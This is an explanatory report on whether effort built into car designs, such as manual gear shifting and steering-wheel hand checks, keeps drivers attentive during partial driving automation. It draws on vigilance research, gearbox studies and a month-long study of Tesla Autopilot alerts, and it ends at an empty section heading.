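# Whether engineered friction and interface constraints keep drivers attentive during automation

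## Why supervising a car is hard, and what the car can check

Many cars now on sale can steer along a motorway lane and hold their speed, but the driver must keep watching because these systems sometimes fail and the driver then has to notice and act. People are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works, so carmakers and researchers have tried to hold drivers' attention by making them grip the wheel, look ahead, answer prompts, change gear or share the steering. Engineered friction is effort like this that a design keeps or adds so that the driver stays involved. Whether it works depends on why attention fails during supervision and on how much of a driver's attention a car can detect.

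### What partial automation leaves to the driver

Partial automation joins two features. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from slower traffic ahead. Lane centering steers continuously to hold the car in the middle of its lane. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise combine the two. Under SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind the numbered "levels" of automation, either feature alone is Level 1 and both together are Level 2. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count as driving automation there, since it acts only for a moment. A summary chart from SAE (2021) divides the work roughly like this:

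| Level | What the system does | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Does the rest of the control work and supervises constantly |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly, and steers, brakes or accelerates whenever safety requires it |
| 3 | Drives, under limited conditions | Drives when the system requests it |

The driver's duty, as defined, barely changes between Levels 1 and 2. A driver who has only cruise control and stops looking will soon drift out of the lane, so having to steer enforces some attention. At Level 2, a driver can stop looking and usually nothing happens. The definitions don't account for this difference. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from an education campaign, says people at Level 2 are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

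At Level 3, the system, not the driver, must notice trouble and issue a request to intervene. SAE's *Automated driving*, an older summary of the standard, defines this request as a notification that the human should promptly begin or resume driving. A Level 2 driver cannot count on such a request. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, certified in 2022, was an early Level 3 system. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025) reports that it worked on German motorways at up to 60 km/h and, from 2025, up to 95 km/h. The level describes the features in use at a given moment, not the car, so a driver's duties may change several times in a single trip as the level changes.

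Level 2 works best in conditions that make supervising it even duller. The magazine SAE Update (2022) gives the typical conditions as free-flowing traffic on interstate-type roads in fair weather. Psychologists tend to use the same kind of drive as an everyday example of monotonous watching.

### Why watching gets worse with time

Laboratory research on the problem began during the Second World War. British aircrews searching for German submarines by radar missed more of them the longer they watched their screens, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He built a test in which, according to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface one step every second and now and then skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips. Shalev puts the rate at 12 in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How one man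 beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, the pointer skipped no more than about one step in a hundred.

People become worse at detecting rare events the longer they monitor for them, a decline researchers call the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review written for the study of tank crews, reports that detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour of a two-hour watch, then more slowly for the rest. In later experiments, the decline was typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15, well within an ordinary commute.

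Some of Mackworth's variations are relevant to what a car might do about it. A half-hour break restored performance fully. Participants who also had to listen for a telephone did worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when they were told to try harder in the one call, an hour in. It made no difference to add a second display with a warning to expect more signals during a supposed danger period. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, treats the call as a salient interruption and notes that urging people to be attentive had no effect by itself. If that reading is right, an alert in a car may rouse a driver for a while whatever its message. This is consistent with a 1958 experiment described in the same review, in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced both the drop in detections and the slowing of reactions, though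 a driver on a motorway cannot stop watching the road for that long.

How closely Mackworth's clock test resembles driving is debatable. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement results largely from forcing people to do an artificial monitoring task. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) concede that laboratory tasks carry no stakes, and cite a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity did not decline. But they also cite studies of automated driving in realistic settings, in which drivers became worse at detecting critical events over time. So the decline does occur in drivers, but Mackworth's curve is a poor guide to its timing because it describes group averages, which individuals rarely follow closely.

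Time on watch is only part of the problem. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about operators of industrial plants, but its argument still applies. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate everything they can and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The remaining job is to watch for failures and take over when one occurs. The better the automation performs, the less reason the operator has to watch it. Skills also fade without use, so the operator who takes over is out of practice when the situation calls for more skill than usual. The operator also lacks what Bainbridge called working storage, a running sense of what the process is doing and where it is heading. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build this up.

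A car driver has some advantages over the plant operators Bainbridge described. The road is in plain view, and most drivers still practise on trips without automation. The driver's main disadvantage is having less time to respond. Bainbridge thought failures that unfold within a few seconds needed a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. Partial automation relies on the driver to handle many failures that unfold this quickly.

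### Whether extra work should help

If idleness causes the problem, the remedy seems obvious: give the driver more to do. The theories of vigilance disagree about this.

In an early simulator study, *Automotive automation*, the psychologists Mark Young and Neville Stanton (1997) found that a significant proportion of drivers could not effectively reclaim control when the automation failed. They later proposed that the mind's capacity for attention shrinks when the workload is light, an explanation often called the underload hypothesis. A driver who has had little to do would therefore meet a sudden failure with less capacity than if he had been driving an ordinary car, however willing he is to pay attention. In *Malleable attentional resources theory*, they tested the idea in a driving simulator at four levels of automation, using a secondary task to measure workload and eye movements to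 estimate capacity. *How low is too low?*, a book chapter on the theory's first experiment, reports that its 30 participants drove manually, with cruise control, with lane centering, and with both. Workload fell under some of the automated conditions, and capacity varied with it. The hypothesis predicts that steady, moderate work will keep capacity from shrinking.

Halin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi that counts against this hypothesis. It found no significant difference in mental workload between manual driving and partial automation, and if workload doesn't fall, there is no reason to expect capacity to shrink. Vasta and Biondi suggest that workload may fall only for drivers who know the system, or late in long drives. The hypothesis could then still hold for the drivers who matter most, but this has yet to be shown.

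Boredom theories make the same prediction but explain it differently. They hold that monotony leads people to withdraw from the task and turn their attention to their own thoughts. Extra work should help if it makes the task more engaging, and Hemmerich and colleagues report experiments in which more varied or more demanding tasks improved performance.

Overload theories predict the opposite. In these theories, watching a nearly empty display for a faint signal is hard work that drains mental resources, which recover slowly. Adding a task should drain them faster. Evidence supports this view too, since many experiments find steeper declines when the monitoring task gets harder.

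The findings of the older experiments conflict badly. When Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, their performance began to decline with the very first signals. When Adams and his colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources, performance barely declined over several hours, although the watchers still missed many signals. Loeb and his colleagues found that extra mental demand helped only up to a fairly low level and then did harm. The National Academies review calls the matter perplexing. One possible explanation is that performance peaks at a moderate workload. A recent experiment found a marked decline at low and high load and none in between, but a further study failed to reproduce the pattern.

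The opportunity-cost model may fit driving better than any of these. In this model, people weigh what they gain by staying on a task against what else they could be doing, mostly without being aware of it. To a driver with a phone in the cupholder, the phone is attractive and another minute of watching seems to gain nothing. If the model is right, the kind of work matters more than the amount. A chore that doesn't affect where the car goes adds effort without making supervision more worthwhile, and could even make it less so.

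### What a car can sense

Attention covers at least three conditions: hands ready to steer, eyes on the road, and an understanding that the situation ahead requires action. A driver can meet the first two without the third, as in test-track trials with Volvo cars where some drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at.

Cars can measure proxies for the first two. A sensor in the steering column measures torque, the twisting force a hand applies to the wheel, and a capacitive sensor in the rim detects touch. A camera tracks the direction of the head or eyes. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) write in *Finding windows of opportunity* that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. A car can therefore only infer engagement from behaviour.

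Vigilance research gives some idea of what the inference will miss. Watchers overlook a signal for at least three reasons, which the Dalhousie review distinguishes. They may have stopped attending to the source, become less able to tell a signal from the background, or grown more reluctant to call anything a signal, often because signals have been rare. A camera will catch drivers in the first group who look away, but not those who daydream while facing forward. It will also miss a driver who sees a stopped lorry but waits because the car has braked for a hundred others.

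Every check on attention has the same five steps: the car senses a proxy for attention, compares it with a threshold, issues a demand, accepts some response as sufficient, and imposes a consequence if no such response comes. Any of these steps can fail. For example, a car that senses torque at the wheel may treat a driver as attentive while he reads messages on a phone with one hand resting on the rim.

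The sensor registers the driver's hand only if it moves the wheel. The system therefore fails to detect an attentive driver with a light touch, while the weight of a slack arm may be enough for it to register a driver who is texting. If the arm doesn't produce enough torque, the car issues an alert after a set time. With a 30-second threshold, a car travelling at 110 km/h covers about 900 metres before the alert. A shorter threshold would catch the phone use sooner but would also interrupt attentive drivers more often. The alert, called an attention reminder, tells the driver to hold or move the wheel or to look at the road. A driver looking at a phone won't see it if it appears only on the dashboard, so most systems add sounds or vibration as they escalate to stronger alerts. When the texting driver hears the chime, he nudges the wheel without looking up. Because the system checks only for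 torque, the alert stops, the timer restarts, and he goes back to his messages.

Some cars slow down when a driver ignores every alert, and some then impose a lockout, which prevents the driver from switching the automation on again for a set time or for the rest of the trip. Mueller and colleagues observe that alerts without physical consequences may fail with people who deliberately misuse a system. But in most cars the driver can cancel the escalation at any point by resuming control, so these measures penalize drivers who respond late but not those who respond promptly and badly. Slowing down is also risky, since the car may end up crawling or stationary in a live traffic lane.

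Manufacturers differ widely in how their cars check whether a driver is attentive and respond when the driver isn't. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) compared seven systems from about 2017. Steering-related measures were the most common proxy for attention, and only General Motors used a camera aimed at the driver. Tesla had at least five stages of escalation after its first warning, Volvo had none, and Infiniti appeared not to react to a disengaged driver.

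### Work that steers the car and work that proves attention

Bainbridge had already noted that a nudge can fail to make operators pay attention. A classic way to make them attend to a steady process is to have them log its readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also observed that manual operators notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they look at to control the plant, though they may be just as poor at noticing changes in the others.

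The same distinction applies to engineered friction. Some of it is part of driving. To shift gears or correct the steering properly, a driver has to notice something about speed, traffic or the lane, and mistakes immediately affect the car. Other friction exists only to show that the driver is paying attention. To press a button when a light comes on, the driver has to see the light, but the press is equally correct whether the road ahead is clear or blocked.

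Work that is part of driving also has limits. It focuses attention on the task at hand, so a driver absorbed in holding the lane may notice little about a car braking three vehicles ahead. It also reduces the comfort for which people buy the automation. An observer can find it hard to tell whether an action is part of driving, because that depends more on what the car does with the action than on the action itself. A slight turn of the wheel moves the car within its lane if the car has cooperative steering, which keeps lane centering on while the driver makes small corrections, but the same turn only silences a chime if the car uses torque just to reset a timer.

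## Manual gear shifting and attention to the road

Changing gear is the most familiar example of effort in driving, and many people who do it believe it keeps them alert. In a manual car, the driver chooses each gear and engages it with a lever after pressing a clutch pedal, which briefly disconnects the engine from the wheels. An automatic gearbox does this for the driver. The manual gearbox wasn't invented to hold attention, so it counts as engineered friction only where a carmaker keeps or imitates it to keep the driver involved. But drivers have used it for over a century, and researchers have compared driving with and without it.

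The argument that manual shifting keeps drivers attentive has three parts. Shifting occupies a hand and the left foot, which makes it harder to use a phone. The right gear depends on what the car will be doing in a few seconds, so the driver has to look ahead for bends, hills and queues. A lapse in attention also has immediate effects, because the engine labours, the gears grind or the car stalls. A writer on Peter Attia MD, a physician's website, drives a manual to "feel deeply mentally engaged". Randell (2015), in *Driving with Attention-Deficit/ Hyperactivity Disorder*, a master's thesis from New Zealand, argues more carefully that drivers of manuals have to keep monitoring road speed and engine speed, which keeps bringing their attention back to driving.

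How much shifting helps depends on how much of a gear change involves the road, and on how often drivers change gear.

### What one gear change requires

Take a driver who approaches a roundabout in fourth gear and will need second to go round it.

| What the driver does | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Sees the roundabout, watches the traffic on it and judges a speed for entering | Looking and deciding |
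| Brakes to that speed | Practised movement, adjusted by looking |
| Chooses second gear | A decision based on speed, engine sound and the current gear |
| Presses the clutch pedal | Practised movement |
| Takes a hand off the wheel and moves the lever | Practised movement, though a beginner may look down |
| Releases the clutch while pressing the accelerator | Practised movement, guided by sound and feel |
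| Puts the hand back on the wheel | Practised movement |

Only the first two steps depend directly on the traffic, and drivers of automatics have to do both too. The manual gearbox adds one decision and several movements. Even that decision depends only loosely on the road, since drivers can usually make it from speed and engine note, and can get it right from habit. *Driver Gear-Shifting Behaviors and Errors* (Trachtman, Heckman and colleagues, 2008) cites survey data in which forgetting the current gear was a frequent mistake. A driver who forgets which gear he is in probably made the last change without noticing it.

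The argument about anticipation still has some merit. A driver who notices a roundabout late has to brake and change down in a hurry, so looking late creates a little more work in a manual than in an automatic. But the extra work comes just when the driver has the least attention to spare.

The larger problem is how seldom drivers shift gears where partial automation works best. They change gear often in town traffic, but on a free-flowing motorway they may stay in top gear for many kilometres. Shifting therefore gives drivers the least to do where they would most need a task while supervising the automation. This also weakens the argument about phones, because a manual driver's hands are as free as any other driver's in top gear, or at a red light with the lever in neutral.

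On a dull road, a task that requires steady effort may keep drivers more attentive than manual shifting does. Randell describes a laboratory experiment by He and colleagues in which people drove along a straight, monotonous rural road in fine weather and in heavy wind. The drivers reported less mind wandering in the wind and paid more attention to driving, presumably because they had to keep correcting the car's course. Manual shifting doesn't require comparable effort on such a road.

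### How practice changes the cost

Psychologists distinguish controlled processes, which need attention, from automatic ones, which need little. Practice makes some controlled processes automatic, a change called automatization. Gear changing was once a standard example of an automatic process, and in 1998 Shinar, Meir and Ben-Shoham tested whether it is automatic. They had novice and experienced drivers take cars with manual and automatic transmissions through a downtown area that required frequent shifting, and measured how well the drivers detected and recalled road signs.

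Shinar and colleagues found that novices in manual cars detected significantly fewer signs than novices in automatics, but found no such difference among experienced drivers. They concluded that shifting is a complex skill that does not easily become automatic.

Manual shifting does not appear to keep drivers attentive. While the skill is new, it takes attention away from the road. Once it becomes routine, it no longer does so, but there is no evidence that it helps either. If shifting made people more watchful, experienced drivers with manual gearboxes should have detected more signs than those with automatics, but they did not.

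The experiment's failure to find a difference does not establish that none exists, and noticing signs is only part of noticing hazards. The setting is a more important limitation, because drivers in a busy town centre already have plenty to do and the underload hypothesis would not predict a benefit from manual shifting there. It would predict one on an empty motorway, but drivers have little reason to change gear in those conditions.

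There may also be an intermediate stage when shifting takes enough effort to keep drivers involved but not enough to distract them. But drivers would reach this stage at different times and leave it as they practised, and a carmaker has no way to keep them there. The same problem applies to any friction that consists of a movement drivers can learn by heart.

### Older drivers

Automatization can also fade. Piersma and de Waard (2014), in *Shifting from manual to automatic gear when growing old*, cite earlier work by Brouwer and Ponds suggesting that practised movements may need attention again in old age, when drivers have less of it to spare. On-road assessments in *Driving characteristics of older drivers*, which covers 80 people aged 70 or over, are consistent with this. Assessors recorded problems with the manual gearbox more often than anything except driving too fast, and lapses of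 attention to signs, road lines and traffic lights only slightly less often.

*Does automatic transmission improve driving behavior in older drivers?* (Selander et al., 2012) provides the most direct comparison. The study assessed 31 older drivers (mean age 75) and 32 younger drivers (mean age 39). Each drove the same route twice, once in a manual car and once in an otherwise identical automatic. Assessors scored their driving using a standard on-road protocol and timed their left turns, which crossed oncoming traffic.

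According to Piersma and de Waard's summary, the older group made more errors than the younger group in both cars, but the automatic reduced the older drivers' errors, including how often they strayed too far left, towards oncoming traffic. Because each person drove both cars, the result cannot be explained by differences between the people who choose each gearbox. However, the assessors could see which gearbox the car had, so their expectations might explain it. Errors on a set route are also only an indirect measure of crash risk. The younger group was in early middle age, so the experiment provides no evidence about beginners.

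Piersma and de Waard then compared manual and automatic gearboxes in a driving simulator. Twenty young drivers (mean age 23) and 16 older drivers (mean age 73) completed the same three drives with each gearbox, and half of each group began with the manual. The second drive had six intersections and a car that suddenly pulled out of a parking place. On that drive, the older drivers had significantly more collisions than the young ones when using the manual, but no more than the young ones when using the automatic. The gearbox did not significantly affect how much the drivers swerved.

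The collision result is weaker than it sounds. There were only 16 older drivers, and none collided more than twice in a condition. The gap between age groups was significant with one gearbox but not with the other, which does not prove that the gearbox changed the gap. Piersma and de Waard also report more crossings of the centre line with the manual, but the test they give seems to be for whether drivers who strayed in one condition also strayed in the other. Such a test cannot show which gearbox led to more crossings. It has 63 degrees of freedom, a number that depends on the size of the table being tested, and for 36 people that fits a table comparing each driver's counts with the two gearboxes. The same problem appears to affect their finding that the gearbox made no overall difference to collisions.

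They also summarize a simulator experiment by Warshawsky-Livne and Shinar on emergency braking, which is relevant to drivers who must take over when a system fails. Reaction times rose with age. Movement time, the time taken to move a foot onto the brake, was longer with a manual gearbox. A driver who notices a hazard equally early in either car may therefore brake slightly later in the manual.

### Drivers with ADHD

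The best evidence in favour of manual gearboxes comes from people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), who find it especially hard to stay attentive during dull tasks. *Manual transmission enhances attention and driving performance of ADHD adolescent males* (Cox et al., 2006) reports a pilot study in which ten teenagers practised on a simulator with both gearboxes and then drove for 30 minutes with each, at 19:30 and 22:30. With the manual gearbox, they rated themselves as more attentive and drove more safely, as measured by a score combining steering, speed control and braking.

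Each teenager drove with both gearboxes, and driving for half an hour late in the evening is closer to monotonous supervision than driving in a busy town centre is. But the experiment had only ten participants, and Cox and colleagues call for replication. Although they describe it as single-blind, the drivers almost certainly knew whether they were changing gear, so expectation may have affected the ratings of attention. The experiment also included no teenagers without ADHD, and a few half-hour drives cannot show whether the benefit lasts once shifting becomes routine.

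Randell rode with 44 people in their own cars, on routes that mixed rural, residential, urban and highway driving. Fifteen took medication for ADHD, 12 had ADHD but took no medication, and 17 did not have ADHD. She scored each driver on eight skills and on overall performance. Among the medicated drivers, those with manual gearboxes detected hazards better and performed better overall. Among the unmedicated drivers with ADHD, those with manuals kept safer following distances. Among drivers without ADHD, the gearbox made no significant difference.

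These results are weak evidence. Randell compared nine scores in each of three groups and found three differences in those 27 comparisons, but chance alone would produce one or two at the usual significance threshold. The evidence for no effect in drivers without ADHD is no stronger, because only four of those 17 drove manuals.

Another of her findings fits the idea that demand helps drivers pay attention. The unmedicated drivers were most attentive in urban driving and had more lapses as the surroundings became less demanding. Urban demand came from traffic, so drivers had to watch the road to meet it.

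The effects of shifting on drivers with ADHD may not carry over to other drivers. Randell cites an experiment by Söderlund and colleagues in which moderate background noise helped people with ADHD do a mental task but made people without ADHD do worse. If extra stimulation can have opposite effects in the two groups, results from ten teenagers with ADHD are a poor basis for designing cars for everybody.

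### The 2026 reports about brain activity

In July 2026, news sites in several countries reported that driving a manual car exercises the brain and may help prevent dementia. The claim came from Ryuta Kawashima, a neuroscientist at Tohoku University best known for Nintendo's *Brain Age* games. He had told the Japanese outlet Best Car Web that driving a manual activates the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning, working memory and sustained attention.

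Some of the coverage presented this as a new experiment. SAYS (2026) referred to a recent study that Kawashima's institute highlighted on 1 July. The Autopian's *That Guy From Those Nintendo Brain Age Games Says Driving Stick Can Help Prevent Dementia* also attributed the claim to a study by Kawashima and his colleagues. Neither article gave the study's sample, design, journal or funder. However, Edwards (2026), in *Driving a manual is good for your brain, says Japanese neuroscientist*, wrote that Kawashima was drawing on his past brain-imaging work rather than a single new paper, and that several outlets had been unable to identify a specific study.

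The reports do contain an argument, which Japanese Nostalgic Car's *Driving a stickshift helps stave off dementia, says Japanese neuroscientist* translates from Best Car. It has three points: a manual driver works the clutch, lever and accelerator while watching the surroundings; having to judge the best gear loads the brain more usefully than driving an automatic does; and driving such vehicles regularly as a hobby is good for mental health and cognitive function. The last two are much stronger claims than that a part of the brain becomes active. Tohoku University's *Ryuta Kawashima, MD* lists Kawashima as Chief Brain Science Officer of a company, NeU Corporation, since 2017, although none of the coverage connects the company with the claim about gearboxes.

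*Cortical Activity while Riding Motorcycles Measured with a Wearable Near Infrared Topography* (Kawashima, Matsumoto and Tanimoto, 2014) provides indirect evidence about manual shifting. Sixteen men who rode motorcycles in daily life wore a prototype headset that uses near-infrared light to estimate activity near the surface of the brain. Part of the prefrontal cortex was more active in those riding road bikes than in those riding scooters. Road bikes usually have a clutch and gears, unlike most scooters, but they also differ in weight, power and riding position. The pattern of activity also depended on which kind of machine the men normally used, so the comparison was partly between two kinds of rider.

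A careful experiment with cars could well confirm that shifting activates the prefrontal cortex, but it wouldn't show that drivers notice hazards sooner. Activity in a brain region doesn't identify the task a driver is working on or measure how well he is doing it. Drivers use the prefrontal cortex when they think hard about which gear to choose, but also when they compose a text message.

In an experiment on pedals, more brain activity went with slower responses. Nagoya University's *高齢の運転者はなぜブレーキを踏み間違うのか* (2022), a press release about why older drivers press the wrong pedal, describes how Nobuyuki Kawai and his colleagues asked students and older adults to respond by hand or foot to the shape and colour of signals. The older adults took longer to decide on a pedal and had more activity across the frontal lobe. Both groups took longer to decide when they had to reach diagonally for a pedal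 than when they pressed straight ahead, and they had more activity in the left prefrontal cortex. Kawai's group interpret the older adults' extra activity as a sign that older people need more of the brain to do the same task. In the release, Kawai warns that older people who normally drive without trouble may press the wrong pedal under an extra mental load, such as talking to a passenger.

The novices who drove manual cars in Shinar's experiment may have been in a similar position. They had to think about each gear change, so their prefrontal cortex was plausibly busier, though nobody measured it, and they missed more signs than the novices in automatics. A habit could protect the brain against dementia over decades without making a driver more attentive on a given trip.

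### Why crash records by gearbox mislead

Comparing crash rates or phone use between drivers of manual and automatic cars is hard to interpret because drivers choose their gearboxes, and the choice means different things in different places. The Autopian puts manuals at under 1 percent of new cars sold in the United States. In Japan they make up 1 to 2 percent, which Edwards describes as largely budget vans and trucks. In Spain and Italy, the shares are 41 and 48 percent, according to SAYS. An American who buys a new manual has sought one out, often because he enjoys driving. A Japanese driver of a manual may have been assigned a work van, and a Spanish one may have bought an ordinary family car.

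If a survey found less phone use among manual drivers in the United States, the gear lever might have kept their hands busy, or people who like driving might both buy manuals and leave their phones alone. Crash rates, on the other hand, could make manual drivers seem less attentive than they are. If many of the remaining manuals are sports cars, their drivers may travel faster and crash more, even if they watch the road closely. Age, mileage, type of road and the car's safety equipment would also complicate the comparison. Researchers can adjust for many of these factors, but how much a person likes driving is hard to measure.

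Randell's results have this weakness because her participants drove their own cars. Half of her unmedicated drivers with ADHD drove manuals, compared with about a quarter of the drivers without ADHD. Those who chose manuals may have had milder symptoms, or may have learned that shifting helps them concentrate. Only the second explanation would support adding clutches to other drivers' cars.

Selander, Cox, and Piersma and de Waard all avoided this problem by having the same people drive both manual and automatic cars. A smaller problem remains because most drivers are more used to one gearbox than the other. Piersma and de Waard note that people who have always driven manuals may need time to get used to an automatic, so a short test could understate what they would gain from switching.

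### Simulated gears and shifting under automation

Electric cars don't need a conventional gearbox, but carmakers have begun to imitate one. Honda sells the new Prelude, a hybrid, only as an automatic, with simulated gear changes that Edwards says are meant to keep drivers feeling involved. AutoBuzz's *A stick shift a day keeps the doctor away, apparently* describes a working Toyota prototype, an electric Lexus with software that simulates gear changes, engine braking and even stalling. It also reports that Porsche has filed a patent for a real gearbox that can switch between a manual mode, with a clutch pedal, and an automatic one.

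These reports describe products, and none mentions a test of attention. How much attention simulated gears could require depends on what the driver has to do. If the car makes the simulated changes automatically, the driver gets the sound and the jolt without deciding anything. A prototype that can stall partly restores the penalty for inattention, since a badly timed change affects how the car moves.

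Simulation would also let a designer decide when the driver must shift. Software could require a gear change every few minutes on an empty motorway, where an ordinary manual needs none. But a change that serves no driving purpose is only a chore, and simulating a stall when the driver missed one at 110 km/h would be dangerous.

None of the gearbox experiments described above had drivers change gear while automation controlled the speed or the steering. Their results therefore apply to partial automation only by analogy, and the analogy may fail because automation changes what a gear change involves. A driver who comes up behind a slow lorry without automation sees it, decides to slow down and then chooses a gear. In a manual car with adaptive cruise control, the car slows down first, and the driver learns from the sound of the engine that he needs a lower gear. He could change gear while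 looking at his phone, so the change would show only that he had heard the engine, much like nudging the wheel in response to a chime.

Changing gear might still help by interrupting the driver, as the telephone call did for Mackworth's participants. When the engine starts to labour, he at least learns that something about the traffic has changed. An experiment would be needed to find out whether he would then look up. The same drivers would need to supervise speed control and lane centering on long motorway drives with each gearbox, after enough practice for the shifting to become routine, and the experiment would need to count the hazards they missed towards the end. It should also include steering failures during a gear change, when the driver has at most one hand on the wheel.

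## Steering-wheel checks and what drivers learn from them

The gearbox experiments did not involve automation, but many partially automated cars check that the driver's hands are on the steering wheel, and researchers have filmed drivers using such cars for a month at a time. The check was compulsory in Europe, where, according to *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI*, drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel with every Level 2 system until 2022. UN Regulation 79, an international rule on steering equipment, required a visual warning 15 seconds after a driver let go, an additional sound or vibration at 30 seconds, and the end of the automation at 60 seconds. A driver at 110 km/h could therefore travel about 1.8 kilometres before the automation switched off.

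### What the sensors register

A torque sensor misses a hand that holds the wheel without turning it. This is a problem when lane centering works well, because a careful driver on a straight road can hold the wheel and let it move, with no reason to twist it. The better the car steers, the less force there is to detect. Engineers can lower the detection threshold, but then the weight of a slack arm is more likely to register as steering.

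A capacitive sensor avoids this problem. A hand close to an electrode in the rim changes how much charge the electrode can hold, so even a still hand registers. But a hand touching the wheel may not be steering, and fingertips resting on the bottom of the rim would count as much as a firm grip.

| What the driver is doing | Torque sensor | Touch sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the wheel lightly and watching the road | May miss the hand | Detects the hand |
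| Watching the road with both hands in his lap | Detects no hand | Detects no hand |
| Resting an arm on the rim and reading a message | May detect the hand | Detects the hand |
| Gripping the wheel firmly and daydreaming | Usually detects the hand | Detects the hand |

Changing the threshold would not help with the daydreaming driver, who is holding the wheel. The choice between the sensors depends largely on how often drivers touch the wheel without moving it. Footage from Tesla cars with a torque sensor gives some idea of how often this happens.

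### How Autopilot's alerts escalated

Mueller and colleagues studied 14 people who had never used partial automation. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology collaborated on the study with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Each driver used a 2020 Tesla Model 3 as a personal car for a month, after half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. Twelve of the 14 were men, and their average age was 39. Cameras filmed the driver's face and hands, the car's screen and the road ahead.

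The cars had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not then use it to check attention. It relied on steering-wheel torque and a few other inputs. The software dated from 2021 and 2022, before the recall in which Tesla changed Autopilot's alerts.

Over the month, the drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. A driver who did not respond went through up to four phases:

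| Phase | On the central screen | Sound | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey icon of hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and an instruction to apply slight turning force | None | None |
| 2 | The icon turns red and the light flashes faster | One short burst | None |
| 3 | The same icon, with the light flashing faster still | Two short bursts | None |
| 4 | Large red icon and a notice that automatic steering is unavailable for the rest of the drive | Continuous | Slowdown and lockout |

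The silent first phase lasted at most about 15 seconds. The timing varied with the driver's behaviour and the road, and three sequences jumped straight from the first phase to the fourth. Of the 3,858 alerts, 3,786 ended during the first phase, after about three seconds on average, and count as initial alerts. The other 72 went further and count as escalated alerts.

In the escalated alerts, the first phase lasted 13 seconds on average. A car travelling at 70 mph would cover about 410 metres in that time, between the first flash and the first sound. Drivers may have been watching the road for some of that distance. Where the footage was clear enough to judge, they spent an estimated 45 percent of the time during escalated alerts looking at the road or mirrors, and 31 percent looking at the screen. The 410 metres do not include the distance the car covered before the alert began.

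Drivers cancelled alerts by nudging the steering wheel in 66 percent of cases, usually by hand but 126 times with a knee or another part of the body. In 14 percent they turned one of the small scroll wheels on the steering wheel, and in 21 cases they pressed a stalk. The researchers could not identify the method in the remaining 19 percent. Autopilot treated the scroll wheels as equivalent to steering because drivers use them to set the speed and following distance. A driver who increases the following distance has probably thought about the traffic, but drivers can turn the same control to silence an alert without doing so.

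The reminder briefly drew attentive drivers' eyes away from the road. In the ten seconds before an initial alert, drivers spent an estimated 77 percent of the time looking at the road or mirrors. During the alert, this fell to 56 percent, while the share spent looking at the screen rose from 12 to 32 percent. The Model 3 has no display behind the wheel, so drivers had to look towards the middle of the car to read the reminder. They soon looked back at the road, but they did not look at it more than they had before the alert.

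The alert also did little to interrupt whatever else drivers were doing. Activities unrelated to driving, such as using a phone or eating, took up an estimated 26 percent of the ten seconds before an initial alert and 23 percent of the ten seconds after it. The figures for escalated alerts were 49 and 47 percent, a difference that chance could explain. The alert had more effect on hand position. Drivers had both hands off the wheel for 48 percent of the time before an initial alert and 35 percent after it.

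### What changed over the month

Initial alerts became more common and escalated alerts rarer. The raw counts exaggerate both trends, because they take no account of how far each person drove with Autopilot on in a given week. Mueller and colleagues therefore also estimated rates per 1,000 Autopilot miles, using a statistical model that allows for some drivers setting off more alerts than others:

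| Week | Initial alerts (count) | Initial alerts per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts (count) | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 793 | 262 | 38 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 866 | 284 | 17 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1,023 | 328 | 8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1,104 | 331 | 9 | 1.5 |

Between the first week and the fourth, the number of initial alerts rose by 39 percent and their rate by 26 percent. The number of escalated alerts fell by 76 percent and their rate by 64 percent. Escalated alerts were so few that the drop is hard to estimate precisely, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall in their rate is 23 to 83 percent.

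The interval for initial alerts is much narrower, a rise of 15 to 38 percent, but it probably overstates the precision of the estimate. The model accounts for differences in how many alerts drivers set off, but not in how their behaviour changes from week to week. With only 14 drivers, a few whose behaviour changed a lot could produce much of the trend. Drivers averaged 276 alerts each, with a standard deviation of 381, so some must have contributed far more than others.

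The researchers also examined how drivers behaved during each alert and for up to ten seconds before and after it. Around initial alerts, the share of time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. The share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points. Glances down or over the shoulder also rose by 9 points, but glances at the screen fell by 8, so the share spent looking at the road probably changed little. The researchers did not measure how attentive drivers were over whole trips.

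Missing video weakens the gaze findings most. Darkness, sunglasses and other problems left the researchers without usable gaze data for 1,229 of the 3,786 initial alerts, and they had no usable footage of the hands for 704. Including alerts with incomplete data did not change the patterns much, but the results will not reflect any difference in how drivers behave at night.

### Alerts for drivers already touching the wheel

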